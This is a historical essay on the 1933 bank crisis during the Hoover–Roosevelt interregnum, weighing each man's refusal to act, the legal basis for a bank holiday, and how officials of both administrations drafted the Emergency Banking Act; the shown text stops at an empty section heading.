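Other governors were easier to persuade. Clyde Herring of Iowa agreed at once. Gifford Pinchot of Pennsylvania was in Washington for the night, but he answered neither the telephone nor the door. Officials finally sent a fire engine to the house, which woke him at about 5 a.m., and he agreed to close his state's banks. Meyer reminded Awalt of the fire engine shortly before Awalt wrote his account. Massachusetts and New Jersey also declared holidays.

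None of the twelve Reserve Banks opened on Saturday. This met Harrison's objection to a state holiday, because foreigners could not collect gold from a closed Reserve Bank. But the closures depended on separate state orders and the Reserve Banks' own decision to stay shut, and a national order had to replace these before business resumed on Monday.

Awalt's dates for that order are wrong as well. He wrote that Roosevelt signed the proclamation "late at night on March 6" and that it covered 4 to 9 March. The text in the *Statutes at Large* (1933) sets the holiday for 6 to 9 March, and a Federal Reserve Board (1933) letter dated 6 March describes the proclamation as issued "early this morning". Roosevelt therefore issued it early on Monday, at about 1 a.m. by Jabaily's account. In a separate proclamation dated 5 March, he had called Congress to meet on Thursday the 9th, three days later than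 Mills had asked him to promise.

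## Why did neither man move first?

Roosevelt closed the banks on 6 March under a law that Hoover had been considering using for weeks. Roosevelt could have given the assurances Hoover wanted at any time, in a few sentences. Each man could therefore have acted without the other. Both gave reasonable explanations for holding back, and both probably also had motives they were less keen to discuss, though some of the evidence for those is weak.

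### Roosevelt's reasons

Roosevelt had told Hoover in December that he would not share responsibility for decisions he had no authority to make. This argument was stronger in February, when Hoover wanted his approval for an emergency order on the banks. By Hoover's description, the draft order would have stopped banks from paying depositors "except for necessities". Until 4 March, Hoover's officials would have decided what counted as a necessity, and Roosevelt would have shared the blame when depositors were refused their money. He would then have had to persuade those same depositors to trust him. Rauchway (2020), in *Washington's winter war*, reports that Roosevelt told an aide that nothing mattered more than getting Americans to trust their government again.

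Roosevelt also disagreed with the policies Hoover wanted him to endorse. Hoover's request that he protect the government's credit was aimed at particular projects. In *Letter from Herbert Hoover to Simeon Fess*, written on 21 February to a Republican senator from Ohio, Hoover (1933) argued that the government could not borrow enough to take over billions in mortgages, lend to cities for public works and develop the Tennessee Valley. By mid-June Roosevelt had signed laws to do all three. Hoover also wanted him to pledge a balanced budget. Roosevelt had promised one in the campaign, but with an exception if "starvation and dire need" required more spending, and Hoover's wording left no room for that exception.

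Roosevelt could fairly say that the voters had chosen this programme over Hoover's, but not that they had chosen his plans for the dollar. According to Rauchway, Roosevelt promised inflation before the election only off the record, because publicity would have ruined the effect. In public he had cited the government's promise to pay its bonds in gold. Most voters had therefore heard roughly the assurance that Hoover now wanted him to repeat. Roosevelt refused at least partly because he wanted to be free to break it.

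If Roosevelt meant to keep devaluation open, silence was probably his best choice. Announcing that he would devalue would have forced an immediate devaluation, according to Econlib's *Scott Alexander on Herbert Hoover*. Anyone with dollars would have demanded gold before 4 March, while it was still cheap. A promise to stay on gold would have trapped him once he took office. Silence avoided both a public lie and an instant run on the remaining gold, although investors were already guessing the reason for it.

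None of these policy objections applied to the emergency order, which Roosevelt could have approved without giving up public works, raising taxes or promising anything about gold after 4 March. Yet by Hoover's account he refused both the order and the pledges. His only argument for refusing the order was that he would have responsibility without authority, and he had set that argument aside in January when he endorsed Hoover's policy on Manchuria.

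### Was Roosevelt waiting for a collapse?

Hoover came to believe that Roosevelt wanted the banks to fail before the inauguration. His main evidence was a telephone call, about ten days before Roosevelt took office, from the industrialist James Rand, who had just had lunch with Rexford Tugwell of the brains trust. According to Rand, Tugwell said that Roosevelt's circle were "fully aware of the bank situation", that it would undoubtedly collapse within days, and that this would "place the responsibility in the lap of President Hoover". Hoover repeated the message in a letter to Rand because he "wanted it in the record". He added that Roosevelt's people would put millions through "hideous losses for a Roman holiday".

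The letter is decent evidence that Rand made the call, but much weaker evidence of what Tugwell said over lunch. Hoover was recording Rand's account of the conversation, and he left out part of it when he printed the letter in his memoirs. Even if the letter is accurate, Tugwell was predicting who would be blamed, and did not say that Roosevelt was holding back to cause the collapse. Tugwell was also not involved in the negotiations with Hoover's Treasury.

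Hoover's other witness was Raymond Moley, who knew far more about those negotiations. Some years later, Hoover asked him why Roosevelt had refused to cooperate. Moley replied that Roosevelt either had not realized how serious things were or had "preferred to have conditions deteriorate" so that he alone would get credit for the rescue. He added that Roosevelt's actions between 18 February and 3 March "would conform to any such motive".

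Moley was beside Roosevelt for much of that fortnight, so his opinion carries some weight. But by the time he wrote this letter, in answer to a question from Hoover, he had become a prominent critic of Roosevelt. He began with "I feel" and offered two explanations without choosing between them. He didn't report hearing Roosevelt say that he wanted the banks to get worse, though the letter was the obvious place to mention it. He inferred a motive from Roosevelt's conduct, which would also fit a man who simply thought the pledges Hoover wanted were bad policy.

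The more innocent of Moley's explanations is hard to accept, because Roosevelt had plenty of warning. After the election, Awalt asked Senator Pat Harrison of Mississippi to tell Roosevelt how bad the banks' condition was, hoping that Roosevelt would start planning and choose a strong Treasury secretary. Harrison said he had passed this on, but Awalt "got no comfort from his report". In the reply to Hoover that he dated 20 February, Roosevelt wrote that very few institutions could pay their depositors in full. He may have misjudged how quickly the banks would collapse, but he knew they were in serious trouble.

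There is no good evidence that Roosevelt wanted a collapse, and his offer on the night of 2 March counts against the idea. He suggested that Hoover close the banks until noon on Saturday, 4 March, which would have spared the New York Fed its worst day. The closure would still have been Hoover's decision. Roosevelt seems to have wanted Hoover to be responsible for everything that happened before noon that day, and he accepted a good deal of risk to the banks to ensure this.

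### Hoover's doubts about the law

Hoover could use a clause in the Trading with the Enemy Act, but his advisers were not sure it was still in force. By his account, most of them thought Congress had probably left the clause in the act by oversight, and that another law had apparently ended all the war powers when peace came. Mills and Senator Glass both held that he had no certain power. Hoover feared that acting anyway would cause "a mass of legal conflicts" and thought banks might refuse to obey.

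Hoover's solution was to act only if Roosevelt approved. As president-elect, Roosevelt could not make a doubtful order lawful, but his approval could make it likely that Congress would soon do so. Hoover's advisers told him that Roosevelt's large majorities in the new Congress could ratify the order within days. Without that prospect, a bank that obeyed Hoover and refused to pay its depositors might be sued, with only an old wartime clause as its defense.

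Attorney General Mitchell's advice is the crucial evidence here, and three versions of it survive:

| Source | When written | What Mitchell advised |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve Board minutes | 2 March 1933 | There was "sufficient color of authority" for Hoover to act if he thought the emergency justified it. But the matter was "not free from doubt", and Mitchell would not advise acting without the new administration's consent. |
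| Hoover's letter to Meyer, in the Federal Reserve Board files | 4 March 1933 | The authority was "inadequate unless supported by the incoming Administration". |
| Awalt's recollections | 1958 | The authority was "a mere shoe string". Hoover should act only if everyone consented and emergency legislation would follow. |

The minutes are the best source, since the Board's staff made them at the time and had less reason than Hoover to defend anyone. "Color of authority" is a lawyer's phrase for a plausible claim to legal power that might not survive a challenge. Mitchell thought that Hoover could act but did not want to recommend it himself. He evidently did not think an order would be hopeless, because he was in Mills's office that evening helping to draft one while the Board discussed his opinion. Two days later, Hoover described the same advice as if it had almost ruled out acting alone.

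According to Awalt, some of Hoover's advisers told the president to go ahead and take the chance. Awalt does not name them, but his editors count him among the "bolder spirits" urging action. Mills, whom Hoover remembered as doubting the power to declare a bank holiday, was arguing for one by 2 March.

Hoover's legal excuse was much stronger in mid-February than on the night of 2 March. A mid-February order would have had to stand for more than two weeks, giving every bank that wanted to stay open and every depositor who wanted to be paid time to challenge it. By the night of 2 March, an order would have had to last only through Friday and Saturday morning, when Roosevelt took over, and a court could hardly have heard a case in that time.

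Hoover's fear that the banks would disobey also looks exaggerated in hindsight. The banks stayed closed when Roosevelt used the same clause on 6 March, although Congress did not confirm his power until three days later. The comparison is not quite fair, because Roosevelt had already called Congress into session and everyone knew he had the votes, while Hoover could not offer the banks that protection. But the New York banks also closed when Lehman told them to, and the directors of the New York Fed had asked for a national order. By that Friday, most of the influential bankers wanted someone else to make the decision.

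Hoover could have dealt with the legal doubt much earlier. He quotes an account from Glass's biography in which Glass told Roosevelt on 3 March that Hoover had looked into the wartime power "a year or two ago". If Glass was right, Hoover could have asked Congress to settle the question before there was a president-elect whose approval he needed.

### The letters to Reed and Fess

Hoover could also have asked Roosevelt for less. In his letter of 18 February he described his request as a statement on "two or three policies", but he was franker in private with his own party. He wrote that he realised Roosevelt, by making these declarations, would have "ratified the whole program of the Republican administration", and that this would mean the "abandonment of ninety per cent of the so-called new deal".

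Rauchway quotes this passage without naming the person Hoover was writing to, but historians usually place it in a letter of 20 February to Senator David Reed of Pennsylvania. Reed had asked for a note to show Democratic senators. Hoover's memoirs include what he called the "pertinent parts" of the letter, but not this passage. He marked a cut where it would fit, just before the warning that "unless this is done" the Democrats risked a complete financial debacle.

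Hoover knew within two days of writing to Roosevelt, before he had any answer, that he was asking the winner of the election to adopt the loser's programme. This is the most damaging evidence against him, because if he had mainly wanted Roosevelt to agree, he would have asked for something Roosevelt could give.

Hoover's defence would be that the New Deal itself caused the panic. If people were withdrawing their money because they feared inflation and heavy borrowing, only a promise of neither would calm them. On this view, Hoover was asking for the only remedy, and it was not his fault that Roosevelt had just campaigned against it. He probably believed this. In the letter to Fess he divided the time since the second half of 1931 into five periods. He blamed the first slump on Europe's financial collapse and credited the first recovery to his own measures, but he attributed every later turn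 to the prospects of Democratic spending and currency proposals. He argued that the economy had slumped in the spring of 1932, when such bills were moving through the House, and recovered after Congress went home, and he thought these proposals were now causing another slump.

In February, Hoover was less certain than he later became that assurances from Roosevelt would stop the panic. He told Fess that they "would allay some fear and panic". In his memoirs, he wrote that ten words could have prevented the panic altogether, and he left out the sentence quoted here when he reprinted the letter to Fess.

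The Fess letter also shows that Hoover was thinking about blame. He expected the Democrats to hold his party responsible for the crisis one day, and asked Fess to tell Americans "the actual truth" when they did. In a covering note, included in *President Herbert Hoover's Letters to Senator Simeon Fess* (Hoover, 1933), he asked Fess to keep the letter private for now because publishing it "would only increase the conflagration". He had no particular wish for anyone to see it unless Democratic leaders misled the public about the origins of the crisis.

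Hoover deserves some credit for keeping a document that might have embarrassed Roosevelt out of the newspapers during the worst of the run. Still, within about a week he had written to Reed, Fess and Rand, and in each letter he stated who would be responsible if the banks collapsed. Tugwell may have said over lunch that Hoover would be blamed for the collapse, but Hoover was working fairly hard to shift the blame to Roosevelt.

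Hoover had other reasons to care about the record. Publishers Weekly's review of Rauchway's book on the interregnum, *Winter War*, quotes Rauchway as writing that Hoover believed the country's future "depended on his return to power". Rauchway (2018), in *The Lame Duck Session Is a Dangerous Time for Congress*, adds that Hoover had aides write favourable accounts of his presidency, and that one of them, who was almost fifty, published an article under a false name declaring that "younger Republicans" saw Hoover as the party's future. Hoover also told an aide, "I certainly hope the crash won't come until we go out."

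That last remark is about as incriminating as Tugwell's and deserves the same caution, since any president would hope that a disaster might wait until he had left. But it does suggest that by the end Hoover, like Roosevelt, saw 4 March as the day the problem would pass to the new president. He was also preparing privately. The day before Michigan closed its banks, he told an old friend, Edgar Rickard, to withdraw "$10,000 in bills" for emergencies, according to Bunk's *The Bitter Origins of the Fight Over Big Government*, another review of Rauchway's book.

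One proposal would have solved both the legal and the political problem. Some observers suggested that Hoover appoint Roosevelt secretary of state and then resign along with the vice president. Under the succession law of the time, Roosevelt would have become president at once. Hoover called the idea "silly". It was legal but awkward, since the Senate would have had to confirm Roosevelt and Stimson would have had to give up his post. It would also have tested whether Roosevelt wanted authority as soon as he could get it.

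### Whose refusal is harder to defend?

Historians and commentators still disagree about this, partly because they focus on different requests. Rauchway blames Hoover almost entirely. He argues that Hoover knew he had the power to close the banks but refused to use it, while trying to make Roosevelt disown the programme he had been elected on. Hoover said afterwards that he would have acted if Roosevelt had cooperated, but Rauchway writes that Hoover "had not offered to work with his successor".

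Rauchway is persuasive on the pledges but overstates the rest of his case. Advisers did tell Hoover that he could act, but Mitchell attached a condition that Rauchway leaves out. On 2 March Mills did offer to work with Roosevelt, on terms unrelated to the New Deal. Rauchway also writes that Hoover saw the panic as a necessary purging of the system, but the remark he quotes in support, that "our effort should be to keep banks open, not closed", suggests the opposite. The reviewer for Bunk admired Rauchway's book but thought it "simplifies a complex period", which seems right.

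Hoover's defenders blame Roosevelt instead. As Econlib summarizes their view, Roosevelt wanted conditions to be bad so that he would have a free hand after taking power, and he turned down even an emergency bank holiday because he did not want to work with Hoover. They are right that his refusals were not only about policy, but their theory does not explain why he suggested on 2 March that Hoover close the banks. Hoover himself was harsher in his memoirs, where he compared Roosevelt's closing of the banks to the burning of the Reichstag, the German parliament building, as a way "to create 'an emergency'".

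On balance, Roosevelt was right to refuse the pledges, which would have tied him to policies he opposed and would probably not have worked. He had much less excuse on 2 March for not promising an early session of Congress, since he expected to call one anyway. Hoover's caution about the law was reasonable in mid-February, but his refusal to sign an order on the night of 2 March is the hardest decision to defend. By then the legal risk was small, the danger to the banks was very large, and Roosevelt could not yet sign an order himself.

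### A war of attrition with a closing date

Two people can behave rationally and still produce a delay that is bad for everyone. In *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, Alesina and Drazen (1991) tried to explain why governments put off dealing with deficits that everybody knows cannot last. They argued that each political group holds out in the hope that another will give in first and pay most of the cost. They did not think it was enough to say that countries wait until things get really bad, because that would mean some countries were simply more irrational than others.

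One of their examples is France in the 1920s. In the autumn of 1922 the finance minister proposed raising everyone's income tax by 20 per cent. Conservatives wanted higher taxes on goods, Socialists wanted a tax on wealth, and between them they blocked the plan. For the next eighteen months France did nothing about its deficit, while inflation rose and money left the country. The programme that finally worked, in 1926, was much like one tried two years before.

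Alesina and Drazen borrowed their model, the war of attrition, from biology. Two animals fight over a prize, and both suffer until one walks away. Each knows how much it is suffering and how much it wants the prize, but can only guess at the other's position. An animal should keep fighting as long as the chance that its rival is about to quit, multiplied by what it would then gain, outweighs the pain of fighting a little longer, and give up when the two are equal.

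The interregnum differed from this in one important way, because both men knew when it would end. Roosevelt did not have to guess when Hoover would give in. On 4 March he would get the presidency and a free hand whatever Hoover did. As Open Letters Review's *Winter War by Eric Rauchway* puts it, he "only need run down the clock". That makes his side of the calculation much simpler. Suppose waiting costs him *c* a day in political damage, *n* days remain, and a free hand is worth *V* to him. He should concede only if

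*c* × *n* > *V*.

The figures below are invented to illustrate how this works. They all use the same arbitrary units, and a free hand is worth 50.

| Date | Days left (*n*) | Roosevelt's cost per day (*c*) | His cost of holding out (*c* × *n*) | The public's loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 February | 14 | 2 | 28 | 10 |
| 25 February | 7 | 3 | 21 | 30 |
| 2 March | 2 | 6 | 12 | 100 |

In this example, the daily harm to Roosevelt triples between 18 February and 2 March, and the daily harm to the public grows tenfold. Yet the total harm he would suffer by holding out falls by more than half, because so few days are left. On 18 February he would concede if the daily harm to him exceeded about 3.6, but by 2 March it would have to exceed 25. He therefore has less reason to give in as the crisis worsens, unless the daily harm to him rises faster than the days run out.

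The public's losses enter the condition only as far as Roosevelt cares about them or expects to be blamed for them. If he had treated even a third of the public's loss on 2 March as his own, he would have lost about 79 instead of 12 by holding out for two more days, and he would have conceded.

As the inauguration approached, both men had less to lose each day by waiting a little longer. Hoover wanted Roosevelt's pledges, and his chance of getting them was shrinking, but he also had less time left to answer for the banks. If he signed a legally doubtful order on 2 March, he would take the risk and Roosevelt would inherit any benefit two days later. If he did nothing, the problem would be Roosevelt's by Saturday afternoon.

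The model explains the stalemate over the February pledges fairly well, but it explains the last night less well. By 2 March Hoover was no longer asking Roosevelt to give up a free hand, worth 50 in the model, but only to promise a session of Congress that Roosevelt already favoured. If making that promise meant a loss of 5 for Roosevelt, he should have agreed in order to avoid even two more days of waiting, which meant a loss of 12.

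Alesina and Drazen's model also fits poorly because Hoover and Roosevelt disagreed about the remedy. The model assumes that everyone agrees one is needed and is fighting only over who pays for it. The condition above also assumes that conceding would have ended the crisis, but Roosevelt doubted that a statement would achieve much. If he thought a pledge had a one in four chance of working, then on 18 February it would have saved him an expected 7, not 28, in exchange for a free hand worth 50. He might then have refused even if he had cared a great deal about the public's losses, and clever bargaining would not be needed to explain his refusal.

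The model also leaves out how much the two men disliked each other. The economic historian Eichengreen (2020) describes Hoover's "intense aversion" to Roosevelt, whom Hoover called a "chameleon on plaid" and accused of dealing "from the bottom of the deck". At their first meeting in November, Hoover talked mostly to Roosevelt's advisers and all but ignored Roosevelt, according to Tax Notes, a tax policy publication.

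Mutual distrust may have wrecked the proposed bargain of 2 March, under which Hoover would close the banks if Roosevelt promised to call Congress. Hoover believed that Roosevelt had already gone back on his word over the debt commission and had broken up the budget deal after first approving it. If Hoover closed every bank in the country and Roosevelt then failed to call Congress, he would be left with a legally doubtful order and no law to reopen the banks. Roosevelt had seen a request for help with foreign debts grow into a demand that he renounce most of his programme, so he had reason to wonder what even a small promise about Congress would lead to.

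## How did officials of both parties prepare the rescue together?

Hoover and Roosevelt did not trust each other enough to exchange a signature for a promise, but their officials worked together fairly easily. Time reported that late on 3 March, after Roosevelt had gone to bed, Woodin and Moley hurried to the Federal Reserve Board's meeting. According to Financial History, the two teams then worked closely to persuade the governors of New York and Illinois to close their banks. They kept working together after the inauguration. Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act on 9 March, five days after the handover, and Hoover's officials had drafted two of its five titles before he left office.

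### Who stayed after noon on 4 March

Mills spent his last morning as Hoover's Treasury Secretary planning what his successor should do. After breakfast he met Awalt, Under-Secretary Ballantine, Assistant Secretary James Douglas, Emanuel Goldenweiser of the Federal Reserve Board's staff and Parker Gilbert, a partner in the bank J. P. Morgan. Nobody had yet ordered a national bank holiday, but Awalt recalled that Roosevelt plainly had no alternative, so they discussed how to reopen the banks afterwards. Mills went on helping for several days as a private citizen.

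Ballantine and Douglas were also Hoover's appointees, but both stayed on at the Treasury, according to *Interview with Mr. Joseph P. Dreibelbis* (1954), a record of a conversation with a Dallas lawyer who worked under Awalt during the crisis. From 6 March, in the first days of Roosevelt's presidency, they ran most of the work on the emergency regulations. These determined much of what American banks could do, and let closed banks do such things as finance shipments of food.

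Awalt and Walter Wyatt, the Board's general counsel, were easier to keep because neither was really a political appointee. In September 1932, Hoover had asked Awalt to become Comptroller, but Awalt declined to take a patronage job so late in the administration and agreed only to fill in. When Roosevelt appointed a permanent Comptroller later in 1933, Awalt went back to being deputy. Wyatt was general counsel from 1928 to 1946, according to the Committee on the History of the Federal Reserve System's *Register of Papers* (1955). Meyer was also still governor of the Board.

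Woodin now had the authority, but Awalt does not mention him bringing a plan. He had a good deal of help from Roosevelt's side, including Moley, fellow brains trust member Adolf Berle, and Homer Cummings, the new Attorney General.

### The proclamation

On Sunday 5 March, Roosevelt and Woodin called bankers, officials and Congress's leading Democrats on banking to the Treasury. Awalt wrote that the group discussed many things but agreed only to recommend a bank holiday. They based the proclamation on one that officials had drafted for Hoover a few days earlier. Cummings approved the new text with a few minor changes, and Roosevelt signed it that night.

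People later disagreed about who had thought of using the Trading with the Enemy Act. Time reported that Roosevelt had remembered the law himself and had it looked up. Others credited Cummings or his staff, but Awalt rejected that story. He traced the idea to 1918, when Milton Elliott, then the Board's lawyer, had wording added to the Act in case the government wanted to stop gold exports. Wyatt had been on Elliott's staff and knew about the clause.

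According to Awalt, the Board member Adolph Miller asked Wyatt in June 1932 for a memorandum on whether any law would let the government stop gold exports or hoarding. Meyer told Wyatt to answer orally instead, saying Hoover was "so jittery" that he might use the power if he saw on paper that he had it. Nine months later Meyer was pleading with Hoover to use it. Awalt presumably heard this second-hand from Wyatt, but he admired Meyer's staff and had no obvious reason to invent it. In the autumn of 1932 Wyatt also told Mills that the Act would serve.

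Hoover's officials were already drafting a proclamation under the law on 2 March, so Cummings cannot have discovered it after the inauguration, though Roosevelt may well have thought of it independently. The new administration also sought legal advice beyond Wyatt's. Frances Perkins, Roosevelt's Secretary of Labor, recalled in an oral history at Columbia University that Roosevelt explained the order and its legal problems to the cabinet just after its members were sworn in, and that he had sent for other lawyers that night.

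### Mills's plan for reopening

Officials could close the banks by proclamation, but they also needed a plan for reopening them. On the afternoon of 4 March Mills dictated an outline of one, with Awalt and Goldenweiser beside him, and sent it to Woodin's hotel. In the covering letter he called it sketchy, offered it as a basis for the next day's discussion and said he would be at home all evening if Woodin wanted to call.

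Mills proposed to close every bank by national proclamation and then reopen them in stages:

- Class A banks, which could pay everyone in full, would open first, with enough currency to meet any demand.
- Class B banks needed help. They would open after a short interval, once the public had seen that the first group could pay. Some might have to reduce what they owed depositors, and the government might have to supply capital by buying preferred stock.
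- Class C banks would stay shut or open only after a reorganization.

Awalt estimated that about 2,200 of the 5,938 national banks belonged in Class A.

Sunday's large conference did not settle on this plan or any other, and it made little progress on Monday. Shortly after noon Mills asked Awalt whether he thought the talks were useful. Awalt said no, and Mills took a few people to his own office to work out a definite plan. He first suggested that banks use scrip, a locally printed substitute for money. Goldenweiser pointed out that the Federal Reserve already had the means to issue currency. The group decided that banks should be able to borrow from the Reserve Banks on almost any asset they had, and that the Reserve Banks would pay them in Federal Reserve Bank notes. These were exempt from the 40 per cent gold rule that applied to ordinary Federal Reserve notes, so New York's shortage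 of gold would no longer limit how much cash the banks could get.

Berle sat in on the drafting, and the plan was in definite form by 2.30 a.m. on Tuesday 7 March. Officials of both administrations adopted it that day and afterwards widened it to include more banks.

Moley wrote in his memoirs that Woodin thought of the currency idea while playing his guitar. Awalt replied that Woodin had got it from Mills's letter of 4 March but "would not have told Moley the origin at that time". Neither version is quite convincing. In Awalt's own narrative, Mills was still proposing scrip on 6 March, and Goldenweiser talked him out of it. Mills did call for plenty of currency on 4 March, but it seems to have been Goldenweiser who suggested that the Federal Reserve issue it.

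### Paste and scissors

Ballantine, Wyatt and the lawyers who drafted bills for Congress then turned the plan into legislation. Dreibelbis remembered that Wyatt did the actual work "with paste and a pair of scissors", assembling the Act from ideas drafted earlier.

All of Title II came from a draft in Awalt's office. When a national bank failed, the Comptroller could reorganize it only if practically every creditor and stockholder agreed, so a small minority could block a plan that suited everyone else. Bankruptcy law already let other businesses get around this problem, and Awalt thought a similar rule could work for banks. Wyatt agreed and helped him write it. Awalt kept the draft locked up until the crisis.

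Title III, on preferred stock, had a longer history. Buyers of ordinary national bank stock took on double liability, which meant that if the bank failed, they could lose their investment and also owe up to the face value of their shares. Few people would buy on those terms in a depression. In March 1932 Franklin Fort, a Newark banker and former Republican congressman, suggested to Hoover that banks issue preferred stock or debentures instead. Hoover seemed to like the idea and sent Fort to John Pole, then the Comptroller. Pole objected that another law to help banks so soon after the creation of the RFC would alarm the public.

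Fort tried again in January 1933, over lunch with Awalt, who thought the scheme would do more good if the RFC bought the stock. The RFC's directors were lukewarm, but Mills encouraged Awalt to have a bill drafted, and he and Wyatt did so. Later Melvin Traylor, the Chicago banker, told Awalt that his bank could sell preferred stock if the law allowed it. Traylor took the idea to Senator Glass, who telephoned Awalt the same afternoon to ask for the draft. Awalt sent a version without the RFC purchases. Glass never introduced it, but in March Wyatt and his colleagues put it into the Act and restored the RFC's power to buy the stock.

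On 9 March Awalt was the only witness before the Senate's banking committee. When a senator asked how many national banks could open, he answered about 5,300 with the new law, or roughly nine in ten, and 2,600 without it, which was fewer than half. Couzens complained that the bill might not help Michigan, and another senator wanted more freedom to issue currency, but the committee approved it. The House had already passed it, in 38 minutes according to the ABA Banking Journal (2024). As far as Dreibelbis knew, Glass had the only copy of the bill in his pocket.

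The officials had not finished sorting the banks when the Act passed. Examiners around the country had spent 8 March telegraphing lists of banks grouped by condition, and Dreibelbis had stayed up all night sticking coloured pins in a map to show Roosevelt where the sound ones were. But on 10 March Awalt still did not know which banks would open. Roosevelt had to extend the holiday past its original end date, as Silber recounts in *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?* (2009).

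### Can Awalt and Moley be believed?

This story is flattering to the people who told it. Awalt was describing his own drafts, and Moley, who had praised Awalt in print, brought Awalt's memoir to the journal that published it. Martorelli (2023) also describes Mills's team as staying to help Woodin, but he lists Awalt and Ballantine among his sources, so his account does not independently confirm theirs.

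Some of the evidence is more reliable than Awalt's 1958 memoir. In *Telephone Conversation with Mr. Gloyd Awalt* (1954), an interviewer noted that Awalt still had memoranda he had written during the crisis and did not want to give them up. *The Logic and Legitimacy of Bank Supervision*, by the historians Conti-Brown and Vanatta (2021), uses his papers and cites Mills's letter to Woodin of 4 March, an account Awalt wrote that month and notes Goldenweiser took on 3 March. Dreibelbis's story of the paste and scissors is also useful because he told it four years before Awalt wrote his memoir. However, he was Awalt's colleague, and he muddled several dates, placing Roosevelt's first radio talk a week too early.

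Conti-Brown and Vanatta agree with Awalt that the officials mattered a great deal, but for a somewhat different reason. They argue that bank supervisors could identify bad banks throughout the Depression but lacked the power to close them. Roosevelt gave them that power, and because the supervisors kept some banks shut, people could believe him when he said the others were sound. Conti-Brown and Vanatta think neither his political skill nor the supervisors' judgment would have been enough alone.

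Awalt was less sure that the sorting supported Roosevelt's promise to open only sound banks. On 11 March Roosevelt read him a draft of the radio talk containing that promise. Awalt began to explain that in the rush there might be some exceptions, but Roosevelt cut him off and said that they were going to open only sound banks. Dreibelbis later admitted to "more than a suspicion" that some banks had opened that should have stayed closed under strict rules.

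### Why it was easier for the officials

The officials shared a great deal of information. Awalt's office held the examination reports on every national bank, which Woodin could not have obtained elsewhere within a week. Woodin and Mills had been conferring since February, so they knew each other's views before they had to draft anything.

Mills also helped by not insisting on recognition. If Awalt is right that Woodin hid where his ideas came from, Democrats may have accepted the plan more readily because they did not know how much of it was Mills's. But Gilbert soon found that nobody wanted a Morgan partner around, and by the time the banks began to reopen, Mills told Awalt that he knew he was not wanted either.

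Officials still disagreed over who would take the blame for decisions to reopen banks. Woodin and Awalt wanted each Reserve Bank to approve the banks that would reopen in its district, because a Reserve Bank that had vouched for a bank would find it hard to refuse it cash later. Meyer and his advisers wanted the Treasury alone to bear that responsibility. When Woodin visited the Board, its staff had a stenographer record every word he said, and he eventually refused to go back. The dispute did not follow party lines, since Awalt, Hoover's acting Comptroller, sided with Woodin, Roosevelt's Treasury Secretary, against Meyer, a governor Roosevelt had inherited. The Treasury got its way within days, although Woodin and Awalt needed until 2 a.m. one night to persuade the head of the San Francisco Reserve Bank to back the reopening of the Bank of America, which had over $600 million in deposits.

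But information, trust and modesty cannot fully explain the success, because the officials had most of these before the inauguration. On 2 and 3 March the same people had produced a usable proclamation, but the two leaders failed to agree on it. The main difference after noon on Saturday was that the new president was willing to sign one.

### Could they have done it in February?

Most of the rescue plan existed by then. Around the time Michigan closed its banks, Wyatt had even drafted a resolution for using the wartime law, according to Selgin's essay for the Cato Institute.

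| Part of the rescue | Before 4 March | Added afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Order under the wartime law | Wyatt had a draft by mid-February | Roosevelt's signature, and confirmation by Congress in Title I |
| Reorganizing failed national banks (Title II) | Complete draft in Awalt's office | Passage by Congress |
| Preferred stock (Title III) | Draft in Awalt's safe, with a copy sent to Glass | RFC purchases restored, and passage |
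| Emergency currency (Title IV) | No draft that Awalt mentions | Goldenweiser's suggestion of 6 March |
| List of banks fit to open | Examination reports, some of them months old | Examiners' telegrams of 8 March |

Officials could easily have declared a national holiday in February, but it would have been hard to end without the currency plan and the list. Michigan's holiday was supposed to last eight days, but the state's banks were still closed when the national holiday began. Preparing the plan and the list was not very difficult, however. Mills's group settled on the plan in about fourteen hours, and the examiners sent their lists within a day of being asked.

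Congress was a bigger obstacle. Awalt wrote that he had no chance to get Title II enacted before the crisis. But the lame-duck Congress passed a resolution on the Comptroller's powers on 25 February, so it could act on banking when members of both parties wanted to, and it might have passed Title II as well. A bill that let the Federal Reserve issue currency against almost any bank asset would have been much harder to pass in February. Awalt thought the shock of the bank holiday explained why Congress was so willing to give Roosevelt the laws he wanted.

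It was doubtful that the wartime law allowed Hoover to close the banks, so he wanted to be sure of new legislation first. But Congress was unlikely to pass any until somebody had closed them. Roosevelt could close them first because he had the votes in Congress to pass the legislation afterward.

Under the bargain that Mills offered on Thursday 2 March, Congress would have met on Monday the 6th and passed a law by Tuesday. The officials actually took about three days, from Monday afternoon to Thursday the 9th, to produce the plan and the bill. If Roosevelt had accepted the offer on the night of the 2nd, they could have started on Friday morning, with the banks already closed, and would probably have had something for Congress to vote on by Tuesday.

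## What did the delay cost, and what would agreement have cost?

Mills's bargain of 2 March might have reopened the banks a few days sooner than Roosevelt did. By a rough estimate, American industry lost between three and five days' production in the whole panic, and most of the hoarded cash was back in the banks by late April. The pledges Hoover wanted in February would probably have done much more economic damage, because much of the recovery of 1933 came from policies they would have ruled out.

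### Banks and depositors

When the government finished its first round of licensing on 12 April, 4,215 banks with nearly $4 billion in deposits were still closed, according to Silber's *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?*. Commercial banks had held $36 billion at the end of 1932, so about one dollar in nine was inaccessible five weeks after the national holiday began. By the end of 1933 the share was about one in thirty, based on Wigmore's figure of $1.2 billion.

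Hoover's claim that institutions with more than 98 per cent of deposits eventually paid in full could therefore be true, but only just. Two per cent of $36 billion is $720 million, so banks holding about $480 million of the deposits still restricted at the end of 1933 would have had to pay in full later. Even then, depositors who waited a year for their money would be counted the same as those who never lost access to it. His figure is also weak evidence of whether the banks were sound in February 1933, because they paid their depositors after Congress had given them emergency currency and access to new capital, and after prices had begun to rise.

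Friedman and Schwartz put the losses from banks that failed between 1930 and 1933 at about $2.5 billion, of which depositors bore slightly more than half. Banks that closed in 1933 account for only part of that, and much of their share would have been lost even without the delay. Examiners kept banks shut when their assets were bad, and they would have found most of the same bad assets in January. Banks had already been failing at an average of about 1,700 a year from 1930 to 1932, and nearly all of that period came before the interregnum.

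The last weeks of the interregnum must have ruined some weaker banks that could have survived a calmer winter, since banks had to sell bonds in a falling market and borrow heavily to pay depositors. But the available totals do not separate these banks from those that were already insolvent. Member banks quickly reduced their debt to the Federal Reserve, from $1.4 billion on 8 March to $500 million by the end of the month.

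The cost of the gold run is easier to calculate. Foreigners' earmarked gold in New York rose by $294 million between 1 February and 4 March. They had bought it at $20.67 an ounce, and in February 1934 the government set a new price of $35, 69 per cent higher. If they still held the gold then, they had gained about $200 million that would otherwise have gone to the United States.

### Output and jobs

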